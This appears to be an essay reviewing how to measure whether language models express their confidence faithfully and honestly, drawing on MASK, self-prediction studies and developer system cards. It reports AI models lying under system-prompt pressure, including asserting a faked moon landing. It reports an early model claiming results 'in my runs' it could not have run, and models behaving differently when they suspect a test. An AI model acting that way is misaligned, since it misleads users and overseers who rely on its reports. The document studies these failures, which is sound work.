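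*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven models on five datasets and found that training to reason did not by itself make the models' wording more faithful to their own confidence. Prompts designed to improve faithfulness did not carry over to reasoning models either. The study's three methods of estimating the models' confidence gave different results for faithfulness on identical reasoning, so a claim of faithful expression is incomplete without the estimator used.

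Even a single estimator needs its settings stated. If a model gives two answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, it gives the first about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and every time at temperature 0. A faithful statement of its confidence would change from "probably" to "certainly" with no change in the weights.

### Four signals in one conversation

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, followed four confidence signals through the same short conversations: the model's stated confidence; the likelihood of its answer, averaged over tokens; the output of a probe trained on the model's first answers and then left unchanged; and P(True), the probability the model gave to its answer being true when asked to choose between true and false.

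Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 TriviaQA questions with 59.5% accuracy, and the user then sent one of four follow-ups after each answer. The last four columns of the table give the average change in each signal after the follow-up.

| Follow-up | Accuracy afterwards | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Says the answer is right | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
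| Disputes it and offers a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Disputes it and offers the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user supplied the right answer, accuracy rose by 25 points while stated confidence fell. When the user only asked again, likelihood rose and stated confidence fell, shifting the difference between them by 0.24. When stated confidence was compared with P(True) instead of likelihood, the shift was only about 0.11. Two researchers studying the same transcript could therefore disagree about how much less faithful the model had become if they used different comparisons.

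Expected calibration error was just as inconsistent. After the user offered a wrong answer, it fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for stated confidence, rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for likelihood, and hardly changed for P(True). The fall for stated confidence is misleading, since stated confidence remained about 0.3 below accuracy on average throughout.

Tran concludes that the signals cannot all be estimates of one underlying confidence. That may be too strong. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell after every kind of follow-up, so it could measure the same quantity with a bias that grows as the conversation continues. The exact pattern is also specific to this model, since Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four follow-ups. Tran describes most of the results as exploratory. But the signals did disagree in other models too, and that matters for testing a claim of faithful expression almost regardless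 of whether they measure different things or measure one thing badly.

A model's internal signals may be no more accurate than what it says. When Qwen2.5-7B repeated a wrong answer after the user asked again, the output of a probe reading its internal signals rose by an average of 0.32, even on questions the probe had not been trained on. The output seems to have tracked whether the model stuck with its answer. The result held for Llama-3-8B but not for four other models.

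### Measuring sincerity

A test of sincerity has to compare a model's statements under pressure with its statements without pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the listener to accept it as true. It defines a model's belief as the model's consistent answer to neutral questions.

Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples contains a proposition whose true value is known, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask the model about the proposition three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the proposition is simply true or false. A judge model identifies which version of the proposition each response supports, and a program compares the results. The scenarios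 build in the intent to mislead, and the researchers don't test for it separately. On 150 examples labeled by hand, the automatic procedure agreed with the researchers' labels 86.4% of the time.

Of ten leading models at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often (26.6% of examples) and Grok 2 most often (63.0%). Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while the honesty score fell (correlation −0.60). A high score on a test of facts is therefore poor evidence that a model is honest.

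The honesty score is one minus the rate of lying, so a model also gets credit for evading the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, so at least 27 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score came from examples where it evaded, refused or had no consistent belief.

MASK's important limitation for confidence is that when a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, the benchmark records "no belief", and nothing the model says under pressure can then count as a lie. MASK therefore does not penalise a model for bluffing when it is split evenly between two answers but asserts one of them as certain. An evaluator could easily adapt the method by asking the model for a percentage with and without an incentive to sound sure, then comparing the two.

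### How far a stated confidence is self-knowledge

Even a calibrated and sincere percentage may be a good guess about how hard the question is for any model, rather than knowledge the model has about itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, including sycophancy, reward hacking and MASK. Most of these concern conduct, but the one closest to confidence concerns the model's accuracy on different academic subjects. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates.

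| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy by subject | Average of nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself from a description | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about itself | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.83 | 0.53 |

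Asking a model about itself gave no better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general. It also shifted the predictions in the model's favor. It lowered the predicted rate on evaluations where a high rate is harmful, by 0.15 when the model saw only a description, and raised the predicted accuracy.

Self-knowledge had little to add on accuracy because models largely do worse on the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy is specific to one model. Fine-tuning can increase that share. If it raises accuracy on law from 60% to 75%, a model that bases its confidence on how well AI systems generally do at law will still report 60%.

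The study also does not test confidence in a single answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation behind one answer may represent facts about that answer but does not represent a rate across many situations. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that a model's activations carry a little private information about whether it will answer a factual question correctly. A stated confidence probably draws a little on this private information and more on general information about how difficult the question is.

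Training a model to describe itself also changes the behaviour it is learning to describe, and confidence training has the same problem. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before.

### What developers ask for and what they report

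Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists calibration, truthfulness and non-deception among the properties Anthropic assesses under adherence to its constitution. The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The summary describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. The honesty tests Anthropic lists in the card cover factual errors in several languages and false premises, and they include the MASK benchmark.

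Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of a later model, has four parts on honesty, none of which compares stated confidence with accuracy. They cover factual hallucinations, MASK, bias in favour of the model's own work, and the use of leaked answers without disclosure.

The factual test comes closest. It adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives zero for abstaining, so answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above one half. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, about the same as Mythos 5, although it abstained less and gave more correct and more wrong answers. Different patterns of answering can produce the same net score. A model that answers 57% of questions and is always right scores the same as one that answers everything and is wrong 21.5% of the time. A model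 can also rank much higher for knowledge than for admitting ignorance. According to the news article *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the same benchmark but fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers when it did not know.

On MASK, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. For example, when a system prompt asked it to, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked, even though its reasoning described the claim as false and "low-harm". Resampling under the same prompt might well produce the same confident claim each time, so a test of faithful expression could pass a response that MASK counts as a lie.

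Anthropic also looked for insincerity in the model's internal activations, using a tool that translates them into text. An early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote a computer game's opponent and reported that one strategy won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code. The tool's output for those words described an invented experiment. Such evidence could help distinguish a bluff from a mistake, but the descriptions are themselves a model's output and can be wrong.

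A review of nine model families by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggests that Anthropic is not unusual in leaving calibration out. They blame convention and propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, that leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat its absence as a methodological flaw. A column would be an improvement, but it could lead readers to compare single numbers that depend on the questions and the confidence signal used.

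### Whether the test questions represent use

The factual test in Anthropic's card allows no web search, but many people use models that can search, and a model with a search tool is a different policy with a different success rate. Answers may also come from another model, because Fable 5.1 has safety classifiers that can pass a conversation to a less capable one. When Anthropic tested the whole system, questions that triggered the cybersecurity classifier went to Claude Opus 4.8. The honesty results come from Mythos 5.1 alone, so they may not describe the answer, or the confidence, that a user gets when asking Fable about network security.

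Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that recent models often suspect a test, and that this suspicion appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. A model might also hedge more carefully when it suspects a test than in ordinary conversation. Developers could look for this by hiding questions with known answers among real requests and comparing the model's confidence on them with its confidence in tests.

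### Error or dishonesty

Suppose a model is calibrated on the questions its developer tested, then states 90% confidence on a new kind of law question and is right 60% of the time. People disagree about whether this is dishonest.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues define honesty by the relation between what a model states and what it believes. Under their definitions, a model that states a false belief, including one about its own reliability, is only making an error if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone. They also warn that if inaccuracy counts as dishonesty, models will look more honest merely because they know more. By the same reasoning, a base model that invents birthdays because its training text left them undetermined is only making an error.

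The opposing view follows from treating calibration as a norm of honesty, as Anthropic does. Someone who says "I'm 90% sure" implies having grounds for the number. A model that says it about unfamiliar questions without such grounds gives a false impression, even if it believes the number. Developers also choose the training, and they have less reason to fix training that rewards overconfidence if they excuse every overconfident answer as an error. The reward models that Leng and colleagues studied gave higher scores to answers stated with high confidence, even when the answers were bad, so a policy could learn to state more confidence than its own samples support without any change in what it knows.

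The disagreement turns largely on what the model could have told the user, and that is partly measurable. There are three cases to separate for the law questions:

- The model's samples agree 90% of the time, and it says 90% whatever the incentive. It is mistaken, and nothing in its samples would have warned anyone.
- Its samples agree 60% of the time, but it still says 90% whatever the incentive. Its own behaviour contained a warning that its words left out. This is unfaithful, and calling it dishonest requires treating the samples as its belief.
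- It says 60% when asked neutrally and 90% when the system prompt tells it to reassure customers. This is insincere on the MASK definition.

"Error" seems the right default, because miscalibration alone is compatible with all three cases. A charge of dishonesty should rest on evidence of the second or third case from the same kind of question. Likewise, a developer cannot infer from good calibration that the model is honest. A company can also overstate what it knows, even if the model is sincere, by testing the model on trivia and advertising it as "well calibrated" in general.

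### A statement that someone could check

"The model is well calibrated" could mean almost anything. A version that other people could test would read more like this, with invented figures:

> Version 3.2 of the model, with its standard system prompt and no search tool, received 3,000 questions drawn at random from those that users of a reference service asked in October 2026. It answered every question once, at temperature 1, and then stated its confidence as a percentage. Two people who could not see the percentages marked an answer correct if its main claim agreed with a published source. On the 2,000 law questions, average confidence was 76%, accuracy was 70% and expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.08. On the 1,000 geography questions, average confidence was 88%, accuracy was 90% and ECE was 0.04.

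Pooling the groups would give an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 77%, a gap about half as large as the one on law. With 2,000 answers, the 95% margin of error on the law accuracy is about two percentage points, so the six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer with less money could grade about 320 answers per group, which gives a margin of about five points.

Results for one version of a model are at best a forecast for the next, so a claim about the model's honesty can soon go out of date. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November.

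The claim should name the confidence signal it rests on, because likelihood or P(True) might give quite different errors from a stated percentage on the same answers. The published details should also include the prompt that asks for the percentage and whether that prompt presents the answer as the model's own, since models state more confidence in answers they appear to have written.

To claim that the model is honest about its confidence, the developer would also need two results on the same questions. One is the gap between the stated percentage and the share of, say, 20 new samples that agree with the answer. The other is how far the stated percentage moves when the system prompt gives the model a reason to sound certain. If the law answers recurred in 95% of samples while the stated confidence averaged 76%, and that average rose to 90% under a sales prompt, the calibration figures above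 would still be true, but the model would have failed both tests.
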